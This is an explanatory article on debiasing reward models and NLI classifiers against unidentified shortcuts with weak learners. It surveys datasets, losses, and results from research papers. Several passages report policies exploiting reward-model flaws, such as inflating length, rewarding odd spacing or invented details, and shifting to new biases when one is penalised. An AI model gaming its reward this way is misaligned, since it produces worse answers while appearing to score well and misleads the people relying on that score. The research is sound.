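# Debiasing reward models against unknown shortcuts with weak learners

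## Reward models, shortcuts and the question of transfer

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response written by a language model. Developers train it on human comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the network learns to give that one the higher score. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can get many training comparisons right by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure.

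Developers mostly deal with shortcuts one at a time, after somebody has noticed them. Research on natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, offers a method that doesn't require specifying the shortcuts. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, and Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained a weak model, the weak learner, and assumed that a shortcut could solve the examples it got confidently right. They then made a full-capacity main model learn mostly from the other examples, for instance by training it on the sum of its own outputs and the weak learner's (a product of experts). It is less clear whether the method carries over to reward models.

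### Natural language inference and two of its shortcuts

An NLI example consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label that records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). In MNLI, the standard large dataset for the task, one premise taken from a conversation is "Met my first girlfriend that way." Its hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", and the label is contradiction. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the dataset, which contains 433,000 such pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. The premises came from existing text, and crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

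This way of collecting data left traces. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one, and negation words became a strong sign of contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how much such traces reveal by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Since the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, the hypothesis alone should give very little information about the label. The classifier still found the right label for about 53% of MNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

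Word overlap is the other well-known shortcut. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right just by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the judge and the actor are swapped in the premise, the rule still predicts entailment, which is now wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

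McCoy and colleagues tested whether models had adopted the rule by building HANS, a challenge set, which is a test set on which a model that relies on a particular shortcut must fail. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, all with high overlap. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then the state of the art, scored well on MNLI's own test data and almost perfectly on the half of HANS where overlap gives the right answer. On the other half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT got every pair that merely swaps subject and object wrong. Other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure largely to the training data, which gave the model too little signal to use that ability. This diagnosis matters for the weak-learner method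 because the method changes what the main model learns from the data without changing its architecture.

A pair is bias-aligned if a shortcut gives the right label for it and bias-conflicting if the shortcut gives the wrong one. Ordinary test sets contain both kinds in about the same proportions as the training set, so they don't reveal a model's reliance on the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons by their location in the image, because each shape appeared only in certain corners during training. Shape and location fit the training images equally well, so the network could not have learned from those images which one its designers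 intended.

### Reward models and the length shortcut

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. It is more up to date, but also longer, more polite and more hedged, and the label does not record which of these differences led the annotator to choose it.

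The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and σ for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability that a person prefers one response to the other is then σ of the first score minus the second, and the loss on a single pair is

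loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ).

If the chosen response scores two points higher, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained the reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* this way, starting from a language model and adding a layer that outputs one number. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A shortcut in preference data is therefore always a difference between two responses, such as one being longer, whereas the negation shortcut in NLI is a feature of a single hypothesis.

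Policy training comes next. The policy π writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty, so that the quantity the policy maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

where π_ref is the model before this stage and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. It is a limited safeguard. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early: it did not buy more true quality for a given distance from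 the starting model, though the result may depend on training settings.

Length shows how a shortcut passes through both stages. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to questions, judged by people), 59.6% in a set of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in a synthetic dialogue set. These preferences are mild, but among responses to the same prompt, the scores of reward models trained on these datasets correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. WebGPT had the weakest preference for length and the strongest correlation, so the size of an imbalance in the labels is a poor guide to how heavily a reward model will rely on it.

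Training a policy against the WebGPT reward model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band. Improvement within bands made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT but 53% on the technical answers, so length explained less of the gain there. A longer answer may well be more informative, so length is not always a spurious feature, which makes it a less clear-cut example of a shortcut than negation in NLI.

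### What researchers know about a shortcut before training

Methods for removing a shortcut differ in how much information about it they require. Some require every training example to be tagged for the shortcut. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a version of MNLI in which each example is tagged for whether it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples contain one of these words and have the label entailment. The tags make it easy to find this rare group and give it more weight. Response length can also be tagged for every example, by counting tokens. But complete tags do not guarantee that the shortcut can be removed. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the dialogue data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

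Other methods require researchers to know the shortcut, but not to mark which examples contain it. If researchers know that hypotheses alone reveal the labels, they can train a model that sees only hypotheses and treat the examples it confidently gets right as the biased ones. The debiasing methods that Utama and colleagues aimed to extend mostly worked like this, using a small model restricted to hand-crafted features of a bias that somebody had to describe first for each dataset.

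An unknown shortcut is one that nobody has identified well enough to measure or label before training. This definition follows Utama and colleagues, who call a bias unknown when the available information is too imprecise for existing methods to pick out the affected examples. A shortcut is still unknown if someone only vaguely suspects that a dataset rewards a certain tone.

For reward models this last case is a practical concern, because audits of strong models keep finding biases that nobody had listed in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examined the reward model then leading RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. They had a language model propose features that might raise the score, had other models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing little else, and kept the features that raised the reward but made the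 response worse according to a separate AI judge. On questions about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. On questions about invented events, it gave higher scores to answers with made-up details, which the judge preferred only 16% of the time. The search found the spacing bias because one sampled response contained a typing error, and anyone listing likely biases in advance would be unlikely to include it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five reward models, also reports biases related to answer position and the writing style of particular language models.

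Newer tools continue the pattern, with weaker evidence. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derives six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, from 50 response pairs scored by one reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) applies a tool developed for NLI to the preference pairs of RewardBench 2 and recovers length and formatting cues that were not specified in advance. The test included no reward model, so the result applies only to the pairs. Apologetic refusals almost always win in the safety subset, which is one of the strongest cues *UNMASK* finds, but it is doubtful that this is a shortcut because the label should plausibly favor refusing a dangerous request.

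Developers who audit for biases and remove them one at a time may miss some. Wang and colleagues do not think their own search was exhaustive, as it found biases in only 7 of 20 topics and depends on a feature appearing in at least some sampled responses. There is also some evidence that removing biases one at a time can backfire. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter policy. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change appeared without the penalty. This result comes from a single small policy, but it is a reason to want a method that acts on many shortcuts at once, including ones that no one has named.

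### What changes when a policy follows the score

The evidence for weak-learner debiasing comes from classifiers, which don't influence their test inputs. Every model tested on HANS, for example, gets the same sentences, built from templates that McCoy and colleagues wrote, so a debiased model that does better there has improved on a fixed set of questions.

During policy training, a reward model scores whatever the policy writes rather than a fixed set of examples. The policy writes more of whatever has scored well, so even a rare error in the reward model can become common in the outputs. Debiasing the reward model changes the resulting policy, and therefore the responses the reward model has to score correctly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set, even if it uses the true reward, can distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved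 the policy's exploitation to another feature, or from one that went too far and lowered true quality. Good accuracy on held-out preference pairs, or on a challenge set like HANS, is thus weaker evidence for a reward model than for an NLI classifier.

The case for transfer rests on two assumptions. The first is that shortcuts are simpler than the intended signal, since otherwise a weak learner will not separate the two. Sanh and colleagues start from the observation that models of limited capacity mainly learn to exploit biases, and Utama and colleagues expect biases to be surface patterns that a model picks up early in training. This is plausible in NLI, where spotting "never" is easier than working out who paid whom. But even in NLI, Gururangan and colleagues warned that easy examples also contain real inference, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The assumption is less plausible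 in preference data, where the better response may be better for an obvious reason.

Shortcuts also have to show up in the training data. A weak learner can pick up only what predicts the training labels, and the main model can unlearn a shortcut only if some pairs contradict it. MNLI had 261 pairs that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut. The bonus for tripled spaces may have no counterpart in the preference pairs, in which case a weak learner trained on them could not detect it. Such a bias might never matter, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, text of that kind may be too far from what the policy normally writes for the policy to learn to exploit the bias. They add that it is hard to predict which biases a policy will exploit.

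## How a weak model is built to capture unnamed shortcuts

A useful weak model must be able to learn the shortcuts in a dataset but not the task itself. Because the shortcuts are unnamed, researchers can't directly check whether a model meets both conditions. In 2020 and 2021, researchers proposed six ways to build such a model, for image classifiers and for BERT, whose standard version has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Some restrict the weak model's data, size or training time. Others change its loss function, or train it together with the main model so that the two learn different patterns.

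### Too little data or too few parameters

Utama and colleagues use BERT for both the main model and the weak model, but they train the weak model on only 2,000 random MNLI pairs, about half a percent of the training set, for three epochs (passes through the data). With so few pairs, it should learn little beyond surface patterns. The weak model then predicts labels for the rest of the training set. Because it has not seen those pairs, its confidence cannot come from memorising their labels.

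To check this reasoning, they planted a shortcut by appending a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI pairs (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral). The digit matched the label in 60% to 90% of those pairs. Early in training on this data, BERT scored 100% on test pairs where the digit was always right and almost 0% on the same pairs with a wrong digit, so it was relying on the digit and ignoring the sentences. But a digit is a very simple shortcut, and the result may not extend to subtler ones.

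Stopping BERT's training early is not enough. After one pass through 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. These probabilities determine how much each example counts in the main model's training, so when they are all close to 0.4, the examples get nearly equal weight. Several passes through a smaller sample make the weak model overconfident, which makes the weights differ more. Utama and colleagues therefore look for settings that give 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples, with more than 90% of predictions above 0.9 confidence. For Quora Question Pairs, an easier dataset in which the task is to spot duplicate questions, 500 examples and four passes were enough. The accuracy range is a rule of thumb, and a model with 65% accuracy could have learned shortcuts or some of the actual task. But the rule requires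 only the training data, so it can be used when the shortcut is unknown.

Sanh and colleagues do the reverse, giving the weak model all the data but very little capacity. Their TinyBERT has two layers and about 4 million parameters, and it reaches 67% on MNLI, against 84% for the standard BERT. They also tried larger weak models. With the largest, at 41 million parameters, the main model scored 28% on MNLI, below chance. On HANS, it correctly classified 97% of the pairs where word overlap misleads but only 3% of those where overlap gives the right answer. A weak model of that size gets most ordinary pairs confidently right, so the main model learns mainly from the remaining pairs, where overlap often gives the wrong answer. The HANS scores suggest that the main model had learned to answer against the overlap rule.

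### What the weak models pick up in MNLI

To see which shortcuts TinyBERT had learned, Sanh and colleagues hand-sorted 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. TinyBERT had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these (43% of the 1,000) had a negation word in the hypothesis. In one such pair, the premise describes Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything." TinyBERT had predicted entailment for another 51%, and in most of these (also 43% of the 1,000) the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words.

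Negation and overlap together cover 86% of the confident errors, and TinyBERT learned both shortcuts without any hint. Its HANS scores are also consistent with reliance on overlap, at 99.8% where overlap gives the right answer and 0.4% where it doesn't. However, the sorting used categories from earlier studies, so it was much better suited to confirming known shortcuts than to finding new ones. Sanh and colleagues noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction, but they left this for later work.

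Utama and colleagues tested whether their weak model finds the same shortcuts every time, since it depends on a small random sample. They trained ten copies with different samples and starting weights, and these scored between 61% and 65% on MNLI's development set. They then divided that set into easy pairs, which a simple classifier using only word overlap got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The weak models scored 79% to 85% on the easy pairs and 56% to 59% on the hard ones. When the simple classifier used only the hypothesis, they scored 72% to 77% on the easy pairs and 48% to 50% on the hard ones. One training run failed and stayed at 33%, the level of random guessing, but such a failure is easy to spot and discard.

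The gaps are large and stable, so the weak models do rely on both shortcuts. But they still score 48% to 59% on the hard pairs, well above chance. Some of that accuracy could come from other shortcuts, since a pair on which the overlap rule fails may still contain a negation that hints at the label. Some of it is probably real inference, and a method that gives less weight to whatever the weak model gets right will give less weight to that too.

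### Early stopping and a different loss

The simplest way to build a weak model is to stop training an ordinary one early, which requires no reduction in network or dataset size. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a model for a limited number of steps and collect every training example it misclassifies. They then train a second model on data in which those examples appear several times. If the first model trained for long enough, it could fit every example, leaving no errors to collect.

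They checked which examples the errors contain, using the version of MNLI with negation tags. Ordinary training does worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, which make up 1.0% of the training data. The first model got 67.1% of these pairs wrong, but they were only 2.2% of its errors, which implies that it got roughly 30% of the training set wrong. Contradictions with a negation word, which the shortcut classifies correctly, appeared among the errors at a fifth of their normal rate, so the errors do favor pairs on which the shortcut fails. This effect is much stronger on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The worst group there makes up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the errors. In NLI, the model also gets pairs wrong for many reasons unrelated to the shortcuts.

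Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point using a validation set in which every example was labeled for the shortcut. When they tuned for average accuracy on Waterbirds instead, accuracy on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% achieved by ordinary training. In practice, then, someone had to know the shortcut to tune the method well, even though training didn't require it.

In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues train the weak model on all the data, with the same architecture as the main model and at the same time. Only its loss function makes it weak. The usual cross-entropy loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Generalised cross-entropy replaces it with

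GCE(p) = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes −log p again. Its gradient, which determines how an example changes the model, is the usual gradient times a factor:

∇GCE = p^q · ∇CE.

Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient, one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, and one with p = 0.01 keeps 4%. Examples the model has begun to get right increasingly dominate its training, while those it gets badly wrong barely affect it, so a model that learned a shortcut first tends to keep using it.

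One experiment tested this on handwritten digits, coloured so that colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. The weak model, trained with generalised cross-entropy, performed close to random guessing on digits with the wrong colour, so it had learned colour and almost nothing about shape. A model trained with ordinary cross-entropy got 45% of those digits right. This difference decided whether the method worked. When the weak model was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the main model scored 50% on a test set with balanced colours, the same as without any debiasing. With generalised cross-entropy, it scored 74%.

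### Weak models that train alongside the main one

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) train a small and a large model together to make a joint prediction. For MNLI, the small model is a neural bag-of-words model, a much simpler network than BERT. The total loss is the loss of the joint prediction plus 0.2 times the loss of the small model's own prediction. The second term favors solutions in which the small model captures any pattern it can represent.

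That does not stop the large model from learning the pattern as well, so they add a condition. Write x_s for the features that the small model extracts from an example, x_l for those of the large model, and y for the label. The two sets of features should be conditionally independent given the label, meaning that once y is known, x_s gives no further information about x_l. Bayes' rule then yields

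P(y | x_l, x_s) ∝ P(x_l | y) P(x_s | y) P(y) ∝ P(y | x_l) P(y | x_s) / P(y).

Under independence, multiplying the two separate predictions, dividing by how common the label is, and rescaling gives the correct joint prediction. Clark and colleagues apply this formula to encourage the models to become independent. They fit each model's last layer to predict the label as well as possible alone, then combine the two predictions with the formula. If both models carry the same cue, such as the word "not", the joint prediction counts it twice and becomes overconfident. Training can lower the loss by removing the cue from one model, and the extra loss term favours keeping it in the small one.

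Dropping the condition lowered the main model's score by 9 points on visual question answering data with altered question-answer correlations, but by less than half a point on two NLI challenge sets.

Joint training mattered more. When Clark and colleagues trained the small model alone and froze it, as Sanh and colleagues do, the main model always performed poorly and sometimes fell close to chance. They had picked small models that do well on their own, and suspect these had learned far more than the bias. Using two models of equal capacity also failed, often doing worse than no debiasing. Both failures resemble what happened with Sanh and colleagues' 41-million-parameter weak learner.

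A weak model can also be part of the main model. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) attaches a small classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers, because the lower layers mostly encode vocabulary and syntax. The classifier weights each word by its importance for the prediction. During training, the method adds random noise to the main model's representation of each word in proportion to that weight, which makes those words less useful to the layers above.

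Each model also affects how much examples count in the other's training. When the weak model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8, the example counts for less in the main model's training. When the main model gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, the example counts for less in the weak model's training. This second rule limits how much the weak model learns from hard examples. Without it, the share of training examples that the weak model got confidently right rose from 18% to 23% on MNLI and from 16% to 28% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

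Some of that extra confidence came from real inference. One MNLI pair is "well his knees were bothering him yeah" and "He was in tip-top condition." The sentences contain no negation and share almost no words, yet the weak model gave the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.77 without the rule and 0 with it.

Clark and colleagues had tried BERT's third and sixth layers as weak models for MNLI without success, and thought that even these might be too powerful. Ghaddar and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their third-layer classifier had to be restrained to work well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined the layers more directly in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, putting a classifier on every layer and testing it on Quora pairs. The first five layers did only slightly worse than the higher ones when word overlap pointed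 to the right answer, but much worse when it pointed to the wrong one. A weak model needs to show this pattern, though the test covers only one known shortcut.

Clark et al. and Ghaddar et al. also tuned their settings on data designed to expose known biases, though both reduced the effect of this tuning by using one configuration across several tasks. Among the NLI methods, Utama et al. provide the clearest procedure for someone without such data.

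### When a shortcut is as hard as the task

All six constructions depend on the shortcut being easier to learn than the task, an assumption that *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) identifies as common to methods of this kind. Nam and colleagues tested it by swapping the task and the shortcut. In their coloured digits, colour and digit predict each other equally well. On balanced test data, a network trained to classify the digit reached 50% accuracy, against 96% for one trained without the correlation. A network trained to classify the colour reached 99.97%, against 100%. In the same swap with photographs and types of image corruption, accuracy at classifying the object fell from 80% to 23%, while accuracy at classifying the corruption fell by about one percentage point.

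A correlation in the data therefore does harm only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the target. Nam and colleagues call this a malignant bias, and call the bias benign otherwise. When the bias is malignant, the training loss on bias-aligned examples drops quickly to zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises before it starts to fall. When the bias is benign, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) repeated the swap with medical images. A model trained to identify an image's source showed almost no sign of using the patient's health condition, although the two were correlated.

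This is reassuring about complex shortcuts, and Clark and colleagues also expect them to cause less trouble because models are less prone to fit them. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *Complexity Matters*. They built artificial data in which each input is a string of +1s and −1s. A function of some positions determines the label, and a function of other positions serves as the shortcut. They could set each function's difficulty separately and choose how often the shortcut agreed with the label.

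In one series of experiments, the real function and the shortcut each multiplied the values at their positions, and using more positions made a function harder. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the real function slowed the network in learning the real function. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the real function even when the shortcut was very reliable, but with limited data the delay left it less accurate. Since real datasets are limited, shortcuts close to the task in difficulty can reduce accuracy in practice.

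Qiu and colleagues then used functions that a network learns in steps, each building on the last, which they consider closer to real data. The network learned the shortcut and the real function at the same time, so there was no early period in which it had learned one without the other. They show that methods relying on such a period can fail completely, and they list Utama and colleagues' method, *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* among these methods.

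If a shortcut is about as complex as the task, a model too weak to learn the task will also miss the shortcut. A stronger one will learn both, and the main model will then avoid both. If the shortcut is harder than the task, the weak model learns the task first. Down-weighting the examples it gets right then discards useful data to guard against a shortcut the main model would probably not have relied on.

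How hard a shortcut is to learn depends on the dataset as well as the shortcut's form. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network learns the spurious feature faster early on when that feature is frequent and gives a stronger signal than the real one. For a reward model, length is surely simple enough for a weak learner to catch, but a preference for confident falsehoods over honest uncertainty may be nearly as hard to learn as judging quality.

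### Versions for larger models

BERT is now a small and old model, and "60% to 70% on MNLI" is little help in deciding how weak a weak learner should be when the reward model has billions of parameters. Some recent work still uses the original method. *DBR* (2025) trains a simple feed-forward network for one epoch on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, with inputs limited to a few words likely to act as shortcuts. It treats the network's high accuracy as evidence that the network measures shortcuts, but high accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a few words can also carry real information about the label.

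The idea came late to large language models. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) found no automatic, training-based debiasing method for these models to use as a baseline, so it used one that requires prior knowledge of the bias. Its own method changes the dataset, and data debiased with the help of Llama 3.1-8B also improved how well a different model, Gemma2-9B, generalised. This is some evidence that the model that finds the biases can be different from the one trained on the corrected data.

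Two methods from 2026 look for the shortcut in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) begins with an ordinary fine-tune using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. It proves that, under assumptions about the complexity of the task and about the correlation, those weights can be used to identify the unwanted factor without anyone naming it. The method then prevents the model from acquiring new reliance on that factor, but preserves the pretrained model's existing use of it. In one test, training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts shifted a model's political slant on unrelated topics. The ordinary fine-tune serves as the weak learner here, although the underlying model is full-sized and the method still relies on an assumption about complexity.

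*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) weakens a model's response to shortcuts without training a second model. It splits the weight change from fine-tuning into components ordered by size and discards the smaller ones, where it finds most of the response to the shortcut. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, this shrank the gap caused by the shortcut up to fivefold while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The reduction was smaller on MNLI. If the shortcut is the only signal in the fine-tuning data, the paper's hypothesis predicts no such ordering, and the only way to remove the bias is to undo the fine-tuning.

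## Training the main model on what the weak model gets wrong

Once trained, the weak model gives a probability to every possible label of every training example, including p_b(c) for the correct label, c. If p_b(c) is close to 1, a shortcut can probably solve the example. If it is close to 0, the weak model is confidently wrong, often because a shortcut points to another label. Utama and colleagues tried three training objectives that use these probabilities. All three change only the main model's loss, and the main model runs without the weak model at test time.

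### Three objectives

Example reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by the probability that the weak model failed to give to the correct label. With p_m(c) for the main model's probability of the correct label,

loss = −(1 − p_b(c)) log p_m(c).

An example keeps a tenth of its usual weight if the weak model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 95% if that probability is 0.05. No example counts for more than it would in ordinary training, so reweighting works only by reducing the influence of easy examples.

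A product of experts combines the two models' predictions during training. For each label j, it multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The loss depends on this joint prediction:

loss = −log [ p_m(c) p_b(c) / Σ_j p_m(j) p_b(j) ].

Multiplying probabilities in this way amounts to adding logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. Training updates only the main model. Suppose the main model initially gives each of three labels a probability of one third. If the weak model gives the correct label 0.9, the joint prediction is also 0.9 and the loss is only 0.11, so the example changes the main model little. If the weak model instead gives the correct label 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and the main model can reduce it only by outweighing the weak model's mistake.

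Both objectives throw away much of what the easy examples could teach. To avoid this, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation. They first train a teacher, a copy of the main model, on the full dataset in the ordinary way. The main model then learns to match the teacher's probabilities, p_t, after a scaling step has flattened them on examples the weak model finds easy:

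S(j) = p_t(j)^(1 − p_b(c)) / Σ_k p_t(k)^(1 − p_b(c)),

loss = −Σ_j S(j) log p_m(j).

Suppose the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, with the correct label first. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the targets barely change, becoming 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. If the weak model gives it 0.9, they become 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27. The correct label still has the highest target, so the main model keeps learning from the example, but it isn't trained to be confident in its answer.

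### The gradient in three cases

Sanh and colleagues analysed the product of experts in the simplest setting, a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is yes. Each model produces one logit, positive for yes and negative for no. Write w for the weak model's logit, which stays fixed, and m for the main model's. The loss is

loss = −(m + w) + log(1 + e^(m + w)).

Its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m + w)), where σ is the logistic function. Training therefore pushes m up with a strength of 1 − σ(m + w), a number between 0 and 1. The table gives this strength for three values of w and three of m.

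| Weak model | Main model wrong (m = −2) | Main model undecided (m = 0) | Main model confidently right (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right (w = 5) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Unsure (w = 0) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Confidently wrong (w = −5) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

When the weak model is unsure about an example, the main model trains on it exactly as it would without debiasing. The main model learns almost nothing from an example that the weak model confidently gets right, even if the main model would get it wrong on its own.

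When the weak model is confidently wrong, the product of experts requires the main model to reach a logit of 5 just to bring the joint prediction up to 50%, and training still pushes it higher. At that logit, ordinary training would have nearly stopped, and so would reweighting, which only multiplies the ordinary gradient by 0.99. The product of experts therefore pushes the main model harder than either, making it overcompensate for the weak model's confident mistakes.

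Sanh and colleagues found examples of all three kinds in MNLI. They also compared the three groups with earlier work that sorts training examples by how a model's predictions on them change during training. Most of the confident mistakes fell in a region where a substantial share of examples are mislabelled. The product of experts therefore gives the most weight to a group that contains both the most useful examples and mislabelled ones, and the weak model's probabilities cannot be used to separate the two.

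### Annealing and mixed losses

A weak model that isn't aimed at a particular shortcut may pick up several at once. It then marks more examples as easy than a model built around one known shortcut, and the main model has less data to learn from. Utama and colleagues respond with annealing, which flattens the weak model's probabilities as training proceeds. At step t of T, they raise each probability to the power α_t and rescale, with

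α_t = 1 − (1 − a) t / T.

The exponent starts at 1 and falls to a, which they set to 0.8. By the end of training, a weak-model probability of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.83 if the other two labels share the remainder equally. Under reweighting, this raises the example's weight from 0.10 to 0.17. With a = 0, the probabilities would end up uniform and every example would count equally.

On Quora Question Pairs, scores on the challenge set fell as a was lowered, and at a = 0 the model performed the same as with ordinary training. Heavy down-weighting early on did not stop the model from learning the shortcut later, so the down-weighting has to continue until training ends.

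Sanh and colleagues instead add the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss throughout training. The effect is similar to annealing, because the product-of-experts loss has the same gradient as the ordinary loss when the weak model's probabilities are uniform. On MNLI, giving the ordinary loss more weight raised accuracy on data like the training set and lowered it on HANS.

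The result was different for reading comprehension. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about short passages, and its challenge version adds a distracting sentence to each passage. BERT scored 54.0 on the challenge version after ordinary training, 54.9 with the product of experts and 56.8 with the mixed loss, so keeping some of the ordinary loss helped on the challenge data as well. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the weak learner had picked up useful information, which the main model should not lose entirely. Length may also carry some useful information in preference data.

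### Results with BERT

The main experiments compare debiasing with and without knowledge of the shortcut. They date from 2020 and use BERT as the main model, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. Utama and colleagues trained on MNLI and averaged five runs for each setting. Ordinary training gave 61.5% accuracy on HANS, and the table shows HANS accuracy for the three objectives. In the "known" column, the weak model used hand-made features of word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests.

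| Objective | Shortcut known | Shortcut unknown | Unknown, with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% |

Without annealing, the weak model that had no information about the shortcut did about as well as the one designed for it. The latter's scores come from earlier papers, so differences of a point mean little. Results were similar on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where accuracy on the challenge set rose from 63.1% to between 65% and 66%, just below the methods with prior knowledge of the shortcut.

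Debiasing without knowing the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary data. With the product of experts, MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, about two points below the version that targeted word overlap. Annealing recovered 1.2 points. Confidence regularisation lost only about half a point, but some of its gain on HANS does not come from the weak model. In *Mind the Trade-off*, where the weak model targeted word overlap, the full method raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1%. Training on the teacher's unscaled probabilities without a weak model reached 64.4%.

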